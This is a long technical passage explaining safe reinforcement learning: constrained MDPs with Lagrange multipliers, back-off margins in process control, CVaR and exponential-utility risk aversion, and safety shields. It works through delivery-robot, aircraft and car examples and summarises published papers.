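The usual framework is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. At each step the agent gets a reward and also a separate number called a cost, which might be 1 in a danger zone and 0 elsewhere. The problem is to

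maximize expected return, subject to expected total cost ≤ d

where d is the safety budget. Both quantities are averages over many episodes, and later costs often count for less, just as later rewards do. The designer never has to state how many deliveries a collision is worth.

Suppose a delivery robot makes trips of ten legs, with a safety budget of 25 per trip. A fast leg earns 1 but has a 40% chance of a bump, which has a safety cost of 10. A slow leg earns 0.4 and never causes a bump. Going fast for the whole trip earns 10 at an expected cost of 40, which is over budget, while going slowly earns 4 at no cost.

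### How training finds the price

Training procedures commonly enforce the budget with a Lagrange multiplier, written λ (lambda). This is the amount of reward that the procedure takes away for each unit of cost, so the agent maximizes

expected return − λ × (expected cost − d)

The procedure improves the policy for the current λ, measures the new policy's average cost, and then changes λ:

new λ = old λ + step size × (measured cost − d)

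If the cost was over budget, λ rises and risky actions become less attractive. If it was under budget, λ falls, though never below zero, and they become more attractive. The procedure repeats these steps many times.

Suppose the step size is 0.004 and the robot adapts fully after each change in λ. If we leave out the constant λd, a fast trip is worth 10 − 40λ and a slow trip is worth 4, so the robot goes fast whenever λ is below 0.15. Starting from zero, λ rises by 0.06 at each update, because a cost of 40 is 15 over budget. At 0.18 the robot slows down. Its cost is then 25 under budget, so λ drops by 0.10 to 0.08, and the robot speeds up again. λ keeps cycling through eight values (0.18, 0.08, 0.14, 0.20, 0.10, 0.16, 0.06 and 0.12), five of which lead to fast trips and three to slow ones. Over the cycle, the robot's average reward is 7.75 and its average cost is exactly 25.

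Five of those eight policies exceed the safety budget, so the robot stays within it only on average. Wilde's thermostat theory of risk describes this procedure quite well, whether or not it is right about drivers.

At the optimum, λ is 0.15, which is how much more reward the robot earns when the budget goes up by one unit. Raising the budget from 25 to 26 lets the robot go fast 65% of the time instead of 62.5%.

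A budget and a fixed penalty behave differently when circumstances change. Suppose the reward for a fast leg rises from 1 to 2. A robot with a fixed penalty of 0.2 per unit of cost used to go slowly, because a fast trip was worth only 10 − 8 = 2. A fast trip is now worth 20 − 8 = 12, so the robot always goes fast and its expected cost rises from 0 to 40. Under the budget, λ rises to 0.40 and the expected cost stays at 25.

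The budget therefore does better than a penalty on the third of the four tests, which is whether the agent refuses to trade safety for reward at a fixed rate. However large the reward, expected cost must stay within the budget. In the earlier example, the margin shrank when the reward for cutting close doubled. A budget of 0.0005 crashes per step would have kept the margin at 2.65.

The multiplier does badly on the first test, which is whether resistance grows before the agent reaches the limit. It penalizes every unit of expected cost equally, from the first to the twenty-fifth, and the penalty per unit falls while the agent stays under budget.

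### Methods then and now

Achiam and colleagues published constrained policy optimization (CPO) in 2017. At each update, CPO looks for the best small change to the policy that should keep the estimated cost within the budget. In 2019 Ray, Achiam and Amodei released Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot has to reach goals or press buttons without entering hazardous areas. Researchers still use CPO as a baseline, and many now run their tests on Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym.

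In 2025, Hazra and colleagues compared their levelling-off incentive with CPO and seven other constrained methods. They describe CPO as slow to compute and weakened by approximation errors, and multiplier methods as prone to violations and oscillation. To reduce the oscillation, one of the methods they tested sets the multiplier with a PID controller, a standard engineering device that responds to the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change.

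Multipliers are still in use. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines a self-adjusting multiplier with a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. The transformer learns from a fixed set of recorded episodes, and an operator can change the trained policy's cost limit without retraining. Earlier models of this type received a desired return and a desired cost, and learned to imitate recordings that matched both. Bai and colleagues point out that this blurs the difference between something to maximize and something to limit, because the model treats the cost limit as a target to hit.

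An ideal agent would usually end up at the same place, although for a different reason.

### The best permitted policy usually spends everything

*Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) states the central result as a theorem. If every policy with the highest possible return is over budget, then every best permitted policy uses the whole budget, with an expected cost of exactly d. The theorem covers problems with finitely many states and actions, and the paper describes the underlying property as well known.

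The proof works by mixing two policies. Suppose, for contradiction, that the best permitted policy uses less than the full budget. Take a second policy that has the highest return possible without a budget. The theorem assumes that every such policy exceeds the budget, so the best permitted policy must have a strictly lower return.

If the agent uses the high-earning policy for a share of the time and the claimed best policy for the rest, expected return and expected cost both change linearly with that share. A small enough share therefore raises the return and keeps the cost within budget. So the claimed best policy was not the best, and the same argument applies to any other policy that leaves some budget unused.

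If the delivery robot always drives slowly, it uses none of its 25-unit budget. Each percentage point of fast driving adds 0.06 to its expected return and 0.4 to its expected cost. It uses the whole budget at 62.5% fast driving (25/40), where its expected return is 0.625 × 10 + 0.375 × 4 = 7.75.

The straight lines come from the occupancy measure, a table of how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Expected return and expected cost are both weighted sums over this table. Averaging the tables of two policies always gives the table of another policy. The robot can therefore follow a single policy that sometimes goes fast and sometimes slowly, instead of choosing between two complete policies before each trip.

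The proof holds whether a unit of cost represents a scratched bumper or a death. If the designer cuts the budget from 25 to 5, the robot goes fast 12.5% of the time and uses the full 5.

### When does an agent leave some of the budget?

The theorem does not apply if a policy with the highest possible return is already within budget. With a budget of 50, the delivery robot goes fast all the time and leaves 10 units unused, because using them would not increase its return. The constraint is inactive, so the robot behaves as it would without one.

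An agent may also be unable to carry out the mix. If the robot's software allows only one speed for the whole trip, its best permitted policy is to go slowly, and all 25 units remain. Fan and colleagues extend the theorem to a limited class of policies, such as those a particular neural network can represent, only if the class contains one that earns as much as the best permitted policy overall.

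Finally, a training algorithm may stop at a policy whose expected cost is below the limit. Fan and colleagues treat this as lost reward, and calculate how much a cautious policy could gain by using part of its remaining budget. It can gain wherever changes that raise its reward also raise its cost. Suppose training leaves the delivery robot with an expected cost of 15, and each extra unit of cost would earn it 0.15 more reward. It could use 5 of its 10 spare units, gain 0.75, and still be within budget.

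Their training method is designed to remove this slack. One part of each update raises the reward in directions that leave the cost roughly unchanged, and the other pushes the cost toward d from either side. This push is proportional to the gap, so, other things equal, the update raises the cost of a policy at 15 about as strongly as it lowers the cost of a policy at 35. An ordinary multiplier falls to zero when a policy stays well within budget, and after that only the pursuit of reward moves the policy toward the limit. The boundary-seeking update also pushes the cost up, even where this brings no extra reward, so it draws the agent toward the limit instead of slowing its approach.

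Fan and colleagues tested the method on a Safety-Gymnasium task in which a simple robot has to reach a goal and avoid hazards. They measured reward, cost and how close the cost came to the limit, counting closer as better. Their method earned the most reward and its cost stayed nearest the limit, while the costs of the two comparison methods, CRPO and ESPO, settled well below it. They show these results in graphs without stating the values, and they warn that one task does not establish a general ranking. Their proof that the cost converges to the limit assumes exact values for the cost and the gradients, which the practical version has to estimate.

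### Training near the limit is unstable

If a policy's expected cost is estimated at exactly d, even a small underestimate means the policy exceeds the limit. The experiments by Hazra and colleagues suggest that many training methods have trouble settling at that cost. They compared the methods on three groups of single-robot tasks, with a cost limit of 25. The Safety-Gymnasium episodes lasted 1,000 steps, so if each step in a hazard costs 1, the limit lets the robot spend up to 2.5% of its time in hazards.

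Some of the methods that earned the most reward never found a policy within the limit. These were FOCOPS and PCPO on two of the running robots, and PCPO and IPO on the Safety-Gymnasium tasks. A third group of tasks included making a simulated ball or car circle near a boundary or reach a goal. Most methods struggled to find a consistently safe policy in this group, which Hazra and colleagues attribute to oscillation near the limit. The delivery robot's cycle of eight multipliers is a very simple version of the same problem.

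In the researchers' own method, a setting called α controls how large the reward for staying within the limit can get. With α at 0.1, the running robots earned higher rewards but frequently broke the limit. At 0.5, they stayed within it and still earned a reasonable reward, and raising α further made little difference. For the ball and car tasks, the researchers set α to 1.0. Their method then kept to the limit better than the other methods in most tasks, with slightly less reward.

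The distance from the limit therefore came from a number that the researchers set for each group of tasks. Their theoretical analysis counts this distance as part of the method's worst-case error, because a policy that keeps moving inward after it has met the constraint gives up reward it could have earned within the constraint. The optimum is therefore at the limit, both for this method, which is built to keep away from the limit, and for a method built to reach it.

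### What an average hides

A robot that incurs a cost of 25 on every trip meets the budget. So does a robot that incurs no cost on 39 trips and a cost of 1,000 on the fortieth, because 1,000/40 is also 25. The first robot scrapes a few walls on every trip, while the second hits nothing until it drives through a shop window on its last. Both have the same effect on the multiplier, which depends only on the average cost.

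Individual trips can also go over the limit by chance. If the delivery robot decides at random to go fast on 62.5% of its legs, each leg has a 25% chance of a bump. About 47% of its trips then have three or more bumps, for a cost of at least 30. *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization* (2020) notes that a policy can satisfy a constraint on average and still be very likely to break it.

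A designer who cares about individual episodes can limit the probability that an episode goes over a cap, for example to 5%. The agent then has a budget of violations, which can be of any size. A limit on conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst cases, would also take their size into account.

An almost-sure constraint is stricter, because it requires every episode to stay within the cap with probability 1. The agent therefore has to track how much of its budget it has used. *SCPO* (2023) gives the example of a ten-step episode with a cap of 5. The agent can take an unsafe action five times and must then switch to the safe one, but it cannot tell when to switch unless its state includes the running total.

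*Saute RL* (2022) adds the remaining safety budget to the state and changes the objective to penalize the agent if that budget falls below zero. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) describes a similar design that penalizes every episode that exceeds the budget.

Under a cap of 25 on every trip, the delivery robot can have at most two bumps, because each costs 10. Its best plan is to go fast until it has had two bumps and then go slowly. No trip costs more than 20, the average cost is about 19.5, and the robot earns about 6.9 per trip instead of 7.75. It now leaves more than a fifth of the budget unused on average, mainly because the last 5 units are too few for a third bump. If each fast leg had a steady cost of 4 units instead, the robot would go fast for six and a quarter legs and use exactly 25 on every trip.

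The remaining budget works as a kind of warning signal, and *Saute RL* points out that an agent can learn to act carefully when little of it is left. But the delivery robot drives exactly as fast as a robot with no limit until its second bump, when it suddenly becomes cautious. The signal also measures how much of the budget the robot has used, not how close the next wall is, and the budget resets to full on the next trip.

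*Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) also puts the remaining budget in the state, and studies how to change the budget during training. According to *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026), this made exploration safer in experiments. The 2026 paper also describes 2024 work by McMahan and Zhu on anytime constraints, which must hold with certainty at every step. They proved that some problems with such constraints are computationally hard.

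If the budget is zero, a limit on the average cost is also a guarantee. Costs cannot be negative, so they can average zero only if the agent practically never incurs any. With this budget, the delivery robot always goes slowly and earns 4.

A zero budget is harder to use when every policy carries some risk, because then no policy is permitted. The measured cost can never be below the budget, so the multiplier can only go up, and the growing penalty may stop the agent from doing its task at all. Training may also fail to meet the budget, as Nangue Tasse and colleagues found with their simulated robot.

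An agent can incur zero cost without keeping a safe distance. If a robot incurs cost only within 2 metres of a wall, it can drive 2.01 metres from the wall indefinitely at zero cost. The designer has to build any safety margin into the definition of the cost or into its limit.

### Setting the limit inside the real one

In a chemical plant, the most profitable steady operating point generally lies where several constraints meet, as *A mixed-integer formulation for back-off under constrained predictive control* explains. But disturbances keep pushing the plant away from that point. If the target is exactly on a limit and the plant is equally likely to vary in either direction, it will be over the limit about half the time. Process engineers therefore normally set the target some distance inside the limit, and they call that distance the back-off. How large it should be depends on how the plant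 responds, what disturbances they expect and how good the control system is.

*Minimum variance MV control* gives the example of papermaking, where the paper must have a minimum thickness. The manufacturer sets the average thickness above the minimum by an amount that depends on how much the thickness varies. As an invented example, suppose the minimum is 100 micrometres and the manufacturer accepts that 2.5% of the paper will be thinner. If the thickness follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 micrometres, the average has to be about 106. If better control halves the standard deviation, the manufacturer can lower the average to about 103 and use less material, while 2.5% of the paper is still too thin. Drivers who speed up after fitting better brakes also trade added safety for another benefit.

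An article on process control from AIChE, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, sums up this practice as "Narrow the variance, shift the target." It shows how to put an annual value on the gap between the product and its specification, so that a company can work out how much it can justify spending to reduce that gap. *Economic plant-wide control design with backoff estimations using internal model control* applies the same reasoning to control systems, and looks for the design that loses the least money to back-off.

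The AIChE article also notes that control specialists reduce the variation but aren't responsible for shifting the target, so a plant may keep an unnecessarily wide margin for a while until someone moves the target. A learning agent with a safety budget has no such delay, because the same training procedure improves its control and moves it toward the limit.

*A predictive modular approach to constraint satisfaction under uncertainty* (2025) describes the trade-off in the production of an antibody drug. The most profitable share of a particular sugar structure on the antibody, 35%, was the lowest share allowed, so a controller that aimed for 35% often fell below the limit. Aiming for a margin above the limit reduces violations but moves the process away from the most profitable share. The paper's method therefore adjusts the margin to minimize the combined loss from violations and caution.

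*Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization* (2020) applies back-off to learning agents by training them on a tighter constraint than the real one. Its method searches for the smallest back-off that keeps the probability of a violation as low as the designer wants, because a larger one would reduce performance. A designer could do something similar with the delivery robot by giving it a budget of 20 when the real limit is 25. The robot would go fast half the time and use exactly 20, so the only margin would be the 5 units the designer withheld.

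An agent can also back off from its limit because it is uncertain about its surroundings. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) notes that many CMDP algorithms are safe only once training has converged, and it requires the agent to meet its expected-cost limit in every training episode. The agent keeps a set of plausible models of how its surroundings respond, and its policy must satisfy a tightened constraint in all of them. Its starting policy must also be within the limit, with some room to spare, under every model that is plausible at the outset.

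Early in training, the models' predictions differ, and the policy has to be cautious enough to stay within the limit under the worst-case model. As the agent collects data, the predictions converge, and it can take higher-earning routes it previously had to avoid. It kept its distance from danger only while it was unsure what would happen closer in. Vignola and colleagues present this shrinking caution as an advantage, which it is if the goal is to earn as much as the limit allows.

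## Does aversion to the worst outcomes keep an agent further from danger?

Suppose one robot scrapes a wall on every trip, at a cost of 25 each time, and another drives through a shop window once in 40 trips, at a cost of 1,000. Both average 25 per trip, so a limit of 25 on average cost treats them the same. CVaR distinguishes them because it averages only the worst cases, and the designer chooses what fraction to count. The worst 5% of 40 trips is two trips. The first robot has a cost of 25 on both, so its CVaR is 25. The second has costs of 1,000 and 0, so its CVaR is 500, which is 20 times the budget.

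A designer can limit the CVaR of cost or train the agent to maximize the CVaR of its return. Other objectives also give bad outcomes extra weight, and a single choice shows how they differ.

### The same gamble under four objectives

An agent can take a sure reward of 5 or a gamble that yields 10 but has probability p of ending in a crash worth −200. How small must p be before the agent gambles?

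A risk-neutral agent, which judges options only by their average payoff, values the gamble at 10(1 − p) − 200p, or 10 − 210p. That is more than 5 if p is below 5/210, or about 0.0238.

Now suppose the agent maximizes CVaR at 5%. If p is below 5%, all the crashes fall within the worst 5% of cases, and the other cases in that 5% are worth 10. Crashes make up p/0.05 of the worst cases, which is 20 times their share of all cases. The gamble is therefore worth 10 − 4,200p, and the agent takes it if p is below 0.00119, a threshold exactly 20 times lower. In this example, CVaR at level α multiplies the crash's weight by 1/α. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) give the general version in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*: CVaR is the worst average that reweighting the outcomes can produce if no outcome's weight may rise by more than a factor of 1/α.

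An agent with exponential utility maximizes the average of −exp(−ax), where x is its total reward and a sets how strongly it dislikes risk. If a is 0.05, the sure reward has a utility of −0.779, the winning gamble −0.607 and the crash about −22,026, so the agent gambles only if p is below about 0.000008. Adding the same amount to every outcome multiplies all three utilities by the same factor and leaves the choice unchanged, so an agent that has already earned 1,000 is exactly as cautious as one that has earned nothing. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA, and researchers have recently tried to train it into language models.

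Finally, an agent with a worst-case objective judges each choice only by its worst possible outcome, so it refuses the gamble whenever p is above zero.

| Objective | Highest crash risk accepted | If a crash is worth −400 | If the prize has no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 in 42 | 1 in 82 | Anything short of certainty |
| CVaR at 5% | 1 in 840 | 1 in 1,640 | Just under 1 in 20 |
| Exponential utility, a = 0.05 | 1 in 128,000 | 1 in 2.8 billion | 1 in 28,000 |
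| Worst case | None | None | None |

The last column bears on the third test, whether an agent refuses to trade safety for reward at a fixed rate. For small risks, the CVaR agent does trade at a fixed rate, though it demands more reward than a risk-neutral agent would. A risk-neutral agent would make the same choices if the crash were worth −4,190 instead of −200. But once p reaches 5%, the worst 5% of cases are all crashes, and no prize can improve them. Exponential utility also limits the risk an agent will accept, because even an infinite prize raises the utility of winning only from −0.607 to 0. A catastrophe penalty sets no such limit. In this respect, CVaR and exponential utility resemble the way most people treat large risks to their own lives.

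Even the worst-case agent needs a threshold in practice, because no real option is completely safe. If the "sure" reward also carried a one-in-a-billion chance of the same crash, both options would have a worst outcome of −200, and the agent would have no reason to prefer either. To avoid this, the designer has to decide which outcomes are too unlikely to count.

By the same reasoning, a risk-averse agent keeps further from danger. In the earlier margin illustration, a risk-neutral agent facing a penalty of 1,000 settled 2.65 units from the safety boundary. An agent that judges each step by the worst 5% of outcomes weighs crashes 20 times more heavily, which adds ln(20)/2, or about 1.5 units, to that margin. It settles at 4.15 units and crashes one twentieth as often. An agent with exponential utility and a = 0.05 settles at 25.7 units, because the weight it gives a crash grows exponentially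 with the size of the crash. If the reward for cutting close doubles, both risk-averse agents still move about a third of a unit closer to the boundary, as the risk-neutral agent did.

### How an agent learns about its worst outcomes

Most reinforcement learning methods estimate only the average return of each action, and CVaR cannot be calculated from an average. Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the whole spread of returns. In one common version, the agent keeps a list of equally likely returns for each action in each state. After each step, it takes the list for the next state, discounts the entries, adds the reward, and moves its old list part of the way toward the result. With 20 entries, the lowest is the estimate of CVaR at 5%, and the average of the lowest four is the estimate at 20%.

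The length of the list limits how rare a danger the agent can detect. Each entry gives the return at the middle of its share of the distribution, so the lowest of 20 entries gives the return at the 2.5th percentile. If the gamble above has a 1% chance of a crash, the lowest entry in a perfectly trained list is still 10, so the agent would calculate a CVaR of 10 when the true value is −32. It would need about 420 entries to detect a crash as rare as its threshold of 0.00119.

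Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Beyond CVaR*, trained agents with lists of this kind. In a simulated trading task, they compared an agent trained to maximize its average return with one trained to maximize the average of its worst 20% of outcomes. The second agent's worst 20% averaged −0.21 instead of −1.36, but its overall average was much lower, at 0.56 instead of 1.43.

Training an agent only on its worst outcomes did not improve those outcomes when the task was to land a simulated spacecraft in wind. The agent trained on its worst 20% of outcomes averaged −13.5 on them, while the agent trained on its average outcome scored −8.1 on its worst 20%. Results varied so much between training runs that this difference could be chance. An agent trained on an equal mix of the two objectives scored best on the worst 20%, at −2.9. Moghimi and Ku suggest that training only on the worst outcomes discards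 useful information about the good ones.

### Training can miss the safe route

Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, examined this loss of information in another family of methods, which run a batch of episodes and learn only from the worst. With a batch of 400, the agent learns from 20 episodes when CVaR is set at 5% and from four when it is set at 1%.

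The discarded episodes may include those the agent most needs to learn from. Greenberg and colleagues built a maze with a short path and a long path to a goal worth 16 points. Each step deducted a point, up to a total of 32. In 20% of episodes, a guard watched the short path and imposed a penalty averaging 32 points. The short path had the higher average return, but the long path had the better CVaR.

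During training, an agent using the standard CVaR method took the long path in up to half the episodes in a batch. None of those episodes was ever among the worst 5%, so the agent never learned from them. In most batches, the worst episodes were all ones in which it had wandered about, met no guard and never reached the goal. They all had the same return, −32, so they provided no information about which actions were better. Greenberg and colleagues call this problem blindness to success. They proved that if the worst quarter of an agent's episodes all have the same return, and it learns from the worst 5% of each batch of 400, its chance of escaping the problem within a million updates is below 1 in 10 million.

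Their remedy was to start training on all episodes and gradually narrow to the worst ones, while the simulator produced difficult conditions, such as guards that imposed large penalties, more often than normal. The agent learned the short path when they used only the gradual narrowing, and it still overlooked the long path when they used only the extra difficult conditions. With both, it learned to take the long path.

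They also tested the method on a driving task, where the agent had to follow an erratic car as closely as possible without hitting it. The car braked hard in about 4% of episodes, and a risk-neutral agent occasionally crashed into it. The improved CVaR agent avoided those crashes, kept a safer distance, and used the accelerator and brake less. Its penalty in the worst 1% of episodes was 28% lower than that of the other agents. The standard CVaR agent kept so far back that it did worse than the risk-neutral agent even on the worst 1%, because falling behind was also penalized. Few experiments have looked at the distance itself, and this one suggests that aversion to bad outcomes can produce a sensible margin when the training works.

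The remedy requires control over the training conditions, which a designer may not have outside a simulator. *Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a method that works without this control. It keeps every episode but counts any return above a cap as equal to the cap. If p is 0.01 in the gamble, for example, a suitable cap is 5. Winning then counts as 5 instead of 10, so the gamble is worth 5 − 205 × 0.01 = 2.95, and the agent prefers the sure reward, as CVaR at 5% requires. The agent still learns how successful episodes differ from failures.

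In a harder version of the maze, all six agents trained with a cap found the long path. A newer version of the standard method found it in two runs out of six, and the original method never found it. The right cap depends on the best policy, which nobody knows in advance, so the program has to estimate the cap during training. When Mead and colleagues started with a high cap in the mazes, agents settled for the short path.

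Caution can also stop an agent from trying the safe route. McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, put a limit on the CVaR of cost in a similar maze. When the guard was rare enough, the agent took neither path, apparently because it overestimated the cost of the long one. They solved this by training several cost estimators and, only during exploration, letting the agent act on an optimistic estimate wherever the estimators disagreed. The agent then found the long path. A designer who does this in the real world accepts more risk during training to get a more cautious agent afterwards.

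### Why the plan changes halfway

CVaR has another problem, even if training works perfectly. Suppose a delivery aircraft faces the choice between the sure 5 and the gamble only in bad weather, on 1 flight in 10, and earns 20 on every other flight. Let p be 0.005.

Before take-off, the worst 5% of flights are the worst half of the bad-weather flights. If the agent plans to gamble, it will crash on 0.05% of all flights, and those crashes make up 1% of the worst 5%. The CVaR of that plan is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 200, or 7.9. This is more than the sure reward of 5, so the agent plans to gamble. Then the weather turns bad and the agent recalculates. Crashes now make up 10% of the worst 5% of the remaining possible outcomes, so the CVaR of gambling is −11 and the agent prefers the sure reward.

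Researchers call this time inconsistency. *Conditionally Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that behaviour which looked best for a future state may no longer be best once the agent gets there. In a small example about hedging a stock option, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Equal Risk Pricing and Hedging* (2021) finds that planning this way underestimates the capital needed by 6%.

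One solution is to make the agent keep to its original plan. In bad weather, it then acts as if it were weighing the worst 50% of outcomes instead of the worst 5%, so it accepts more risk than the designer might expect from the setting. Moghimi and Ku show how to calculate these changing percentages from the learned distribution, so that a designer can at least see them.

An agent that keeps to its plan also has to track its total reward, because only totals below a certain target affect its CVaR. This can make it careless after a good run. If the target is 10 and the agent has already collected 300, a crash worth −200 leaves it with 100, which is still above the target, so the crash does not affect its CVaR. A pilot, by contrast, can die in a crash however much they have earned. Exponential utility avoids this problem, as long as later rewards are not discounted, because past rewards do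 not affect which action is best.

The other solution is to apply CVaR at every step, to values that are themselves CVaRs of what follows. The aircraft would then plan from the start to take the sure reward, and would stick to that plan. But the weights multiply across steps, so three unlikely pieces of bad luck in a row can count 8,000 times (20 × 20 × 20) as much as their probability warrants. Mead and colleagues note that such measures are hard to interpret and can make an agent too cautious or too optimistic, and *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023) adds that they are short-sighted.

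### A crash that is not in the data

All of these objectives depend on the agent's estimate of how likely a crash is. CVaR at 10% can multiply the weight of a crash by ten, but that weight stays at zero if the agent has never recorded a crash and estimates its probability as zero.

Löhr and colleagues tested this case with a simulated car on a grid of 64 open cells. The car gained 40 points for reaching its target and lost 1 point per step. It lost 8 points if it crashed, which ended the drive. The direct route took 8 steps and crossed three hazard cells, each with a 10% chance of a crash, so the car crashed on about 27% of drives (1 − 0.9³). Even so, the direct route had an expected reward of 20.4, while a safe detour of 26 steps always earned 14.

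Löhr and colleagues compared three agents that planned from a fixed set of records and could not explore. Each set had 1,000 observations of every ordinary cell but only 1 to 50 of each hazard cell. For each number of hazard observations, they used 150 sets of records, and they tested each plan on 1,000 drives.

The first agent maximized its average reward, using the recorded share of crashes in each cell as the probability. It nearly always drove through the hazard and crashed on about 27% of drives. The second used the same probabilities but maximized CVaR at 10%. It took the detour once it had enough observations of the hazard cells. With few observations, it often had no crash on record and drove straight in, like the first agent. If a cell has a 10% chance of a crash, eight observations will include no crashes about 43% of the time.

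The third agent used a credal set, which is a range of probabilities that the data have not ruled out. It kept any crash probability that made the records at least 15% as likely as the best-fitting probability did. After one observation without a crash, the range for a cell ran from 0 to 0.85. The upper limit fell to 0.21 after eight such observations and to 0.09 after 20. The agent chose the route with the best CVaR under the least favourable probabilities in these ranges. It took the detour every time and never crashed.

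This could work even when the range did not contain the true probability. After 20 crash-free observations, the upper end of the range was 0.09, slightly below the true probability of 0.1. Three cells at 0.09 each still give a 25% chance of a crash, which is far too high for an agent that weighs the worst 10% of outcomes.

On a larger map, a belt of 329 hazard cells gave the shortcut a 13.5% chance of a crash. The CVaR agent with a single estimate for each cell took the shortcut in every trial up to 67 observations per cell, and in 73% of trials at 90. It was safe only from 167 observations per cell. One likely reason is that it could plan a route through cells that happened to have no recorded crashes, so its planning selected cells where the estimates were too low. The agent with a range for each cell took the detour from the first observation.

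The extra caution reduced the expected reward by 6.4 points per drive on the small map, nearly a third, but by only about 3% on the large one. The third agent also needed far more data about safe places, because the method makes an agent wary of unfamiliar places, even harmless ones. With 1,000 crash-free observations of each ordinary cell, its least favourable estimate of the chance of a crash on the detour was still 4.6%. With 100 observations of each, the same formula would give 38%, and the agent could no longer tell that the detour was safe.

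In another of their experiments, a simulated triage task, some patients with sepsis had unusual symptoms that rarely appeared in the training data. Decisions based on ranges reduced the average cost of the worst cases from 10.2 to 6.7 but raised the overall average cost from 1.63 to 1.97. A method trained in the usual way on its worst losses avoided disasters when the data included at least a few of the unusual patients, but failed as badly as ordinary training when the data included none.

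The ranges therefore help with part of the second test, which concerns hazards nobody listed. They protect against a crash that has never happened in a given place, but the designer still had to list crashing as a possible outcome and assign it a penalty. Their protection also fades as the agent makes more observations without a crash. If each hazard cell on the small map had gone 500 observations without one, the top of its range would be about 0.4%, and the agent would take the shortcut. A cell with a real crash probability of 10% would almost certainly have produced a crash by then, but a cell with a much lower probability might not have. The agent would treat the lack of crashes there much as the plant operator treated 1,000 quiet shifts.

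## Does a shield teach caution or replace it?

Penalties, budgets and risk-averse objectives change what an agent is trying to maximize, so they work only if the agent learns well. A shield is a separate mechanism that leaves the objective alone and instead checks each action the agent proposes, blocking or replacing any that could lead to an accident. Robotics engineers often call it a safety filter.

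### Safe now, but unable to stop

To build a shield, a designer needs a model of how the system moves and a list of the states that count as accidents. The shield must block actions that make a later accident unavoidable, as well as those that cause one immediately. Suppose a car is driving toward a wall at 20 metres per second and can slow down by at most 6 metres per second every second. It needs about 33 metres to stop. If the wall is 25 metres away, the car will hit it at 10 metres per second even if it brakes as hard as it can.

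Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, describe this difference with two sets of states. The safe set contains every state that breaks no constraint now. The feasible set contains every state from which the agent's current policy will never break one. The car at 25 metres is in the safe set but outside the feasible set. A car at 40 metres could still stop in time, but if its policy never brakes harder than 4 metres per second squared, it would need 50 metres, so it is also outside the feasible set.

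A shield can overrule the policy, so it can use a larger set, made up of every state from which some sequence of actions would keep the system safe. A set is control-invariant if every state in it has at least one action certain to keep the system in the set. For the car, the largest such set contains every combination of speed and distance that leaves it room to stop.

### Replacing, correcting or masking an action

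At each step, the shield checks whether the proposed action would keep the system in this set. Suppose the car chooses an action every half second and is 45 metres from the wall. If it coasts, it will be 35 metres away at the next step, which is enough room to stop, so the shield allows it. If the car then proposes to coast again, the shield intervenes, because 25 metres would be too close to stop.

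*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) divides shields into three types by how they intervene. One type, action replacement, swaps an unsafe action for a safe one, which the shield either picks at random or takes from a failsafe controller. A failsafe controller for the car might brake at the full 6 metres per second every second.

Action projection chooses the safe action closest to the one the agent proposed. For the car, this means braking at about 4.9. After half a second, the car would be exactly at its stopping distance, and from then on only full braking would be safe. In experiments by Krasowski and colleagues, a few unsafe proposals in a row could likewise leave the agent with very few safe actions.

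Action masking removes the unsafe actions before the agent chooses. Suppose the agent would coast with 60% probability, brake at 5 with 30% and brake at 6 with 10%. The mask removes coasting, and the other two probabilities rise in proportion, to 75% and 25%.

### How designers build the check

Alshiekh and colleagues introduced one of the earliest shields for reinforcement learning in 2018. As Krasowski and colleagues describe it, the designer writes the safety rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always, never or eventually happen. One rule might be that a robot must never enter a loading bay while a truck is moving there. A program turns the rules into an automaton, a kind of flow chart that tracks events relevant to the rules, and uses it to find the actions that could lead to a violation.

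The agent submits a ranked list of actions, and the shield carries out the highest-ranked safe one. If none is safe, it picks a safe action at random. The method suits only small problems with discrete states, because the work of building the automaton grows exponentially with the number of states.

Control barrier functions work with continuous quantities such as speed and distance. The function gives each state a number h, which is positive inside the region the shield protects and zero at its edge. The shield limits how fast h can fall, and the limit gets stricter as h gets smaller. In a simple version, the rule is

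rate of change of h ≥ −k·h

Suppose h is a robot's distance from a wall in metres, k is 0.5 per second, and the shield can set the robot's speed directly. The robot can then approach the wall at up to 5 metres per second from 10 metres away and up to 1 metre per second from 2 metres away.

This resistance grows before the robot reaches the limit, as the first of the four tests requires. However, an agent that keeps pushing forward will still be only 7 centimetres from the wall after ten seconds. The barrier slows the robot but gives the agent no reason to stop. A suitable function is also hard to construct, especially when obstacles move.

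A third kind of shield, the model predictive safety filter, does not need the whole set of recoverable states in advance. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) uses one to control a small drone. At each step, the filter searches for a plan that begins with the proposed action and ends in a state where a backup controller can keep the drone safe indefinitely. If it finds no such plan, it searches for the smallest change to the action that makes one possible.

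### Why would a shielded agent stay back?

If the shield works, the agent never crashes during training, so it cannot learn from a crash. It may also fail to learn that its proposals are unsafe. In the car example, a shield that uses projection makes the car brake at 4.9 whether the agent proposes to coast, to brake at 2 or to brake at 4. The agent gets the same reward in all three cases, so it has no reason to prefer one proposal to another.

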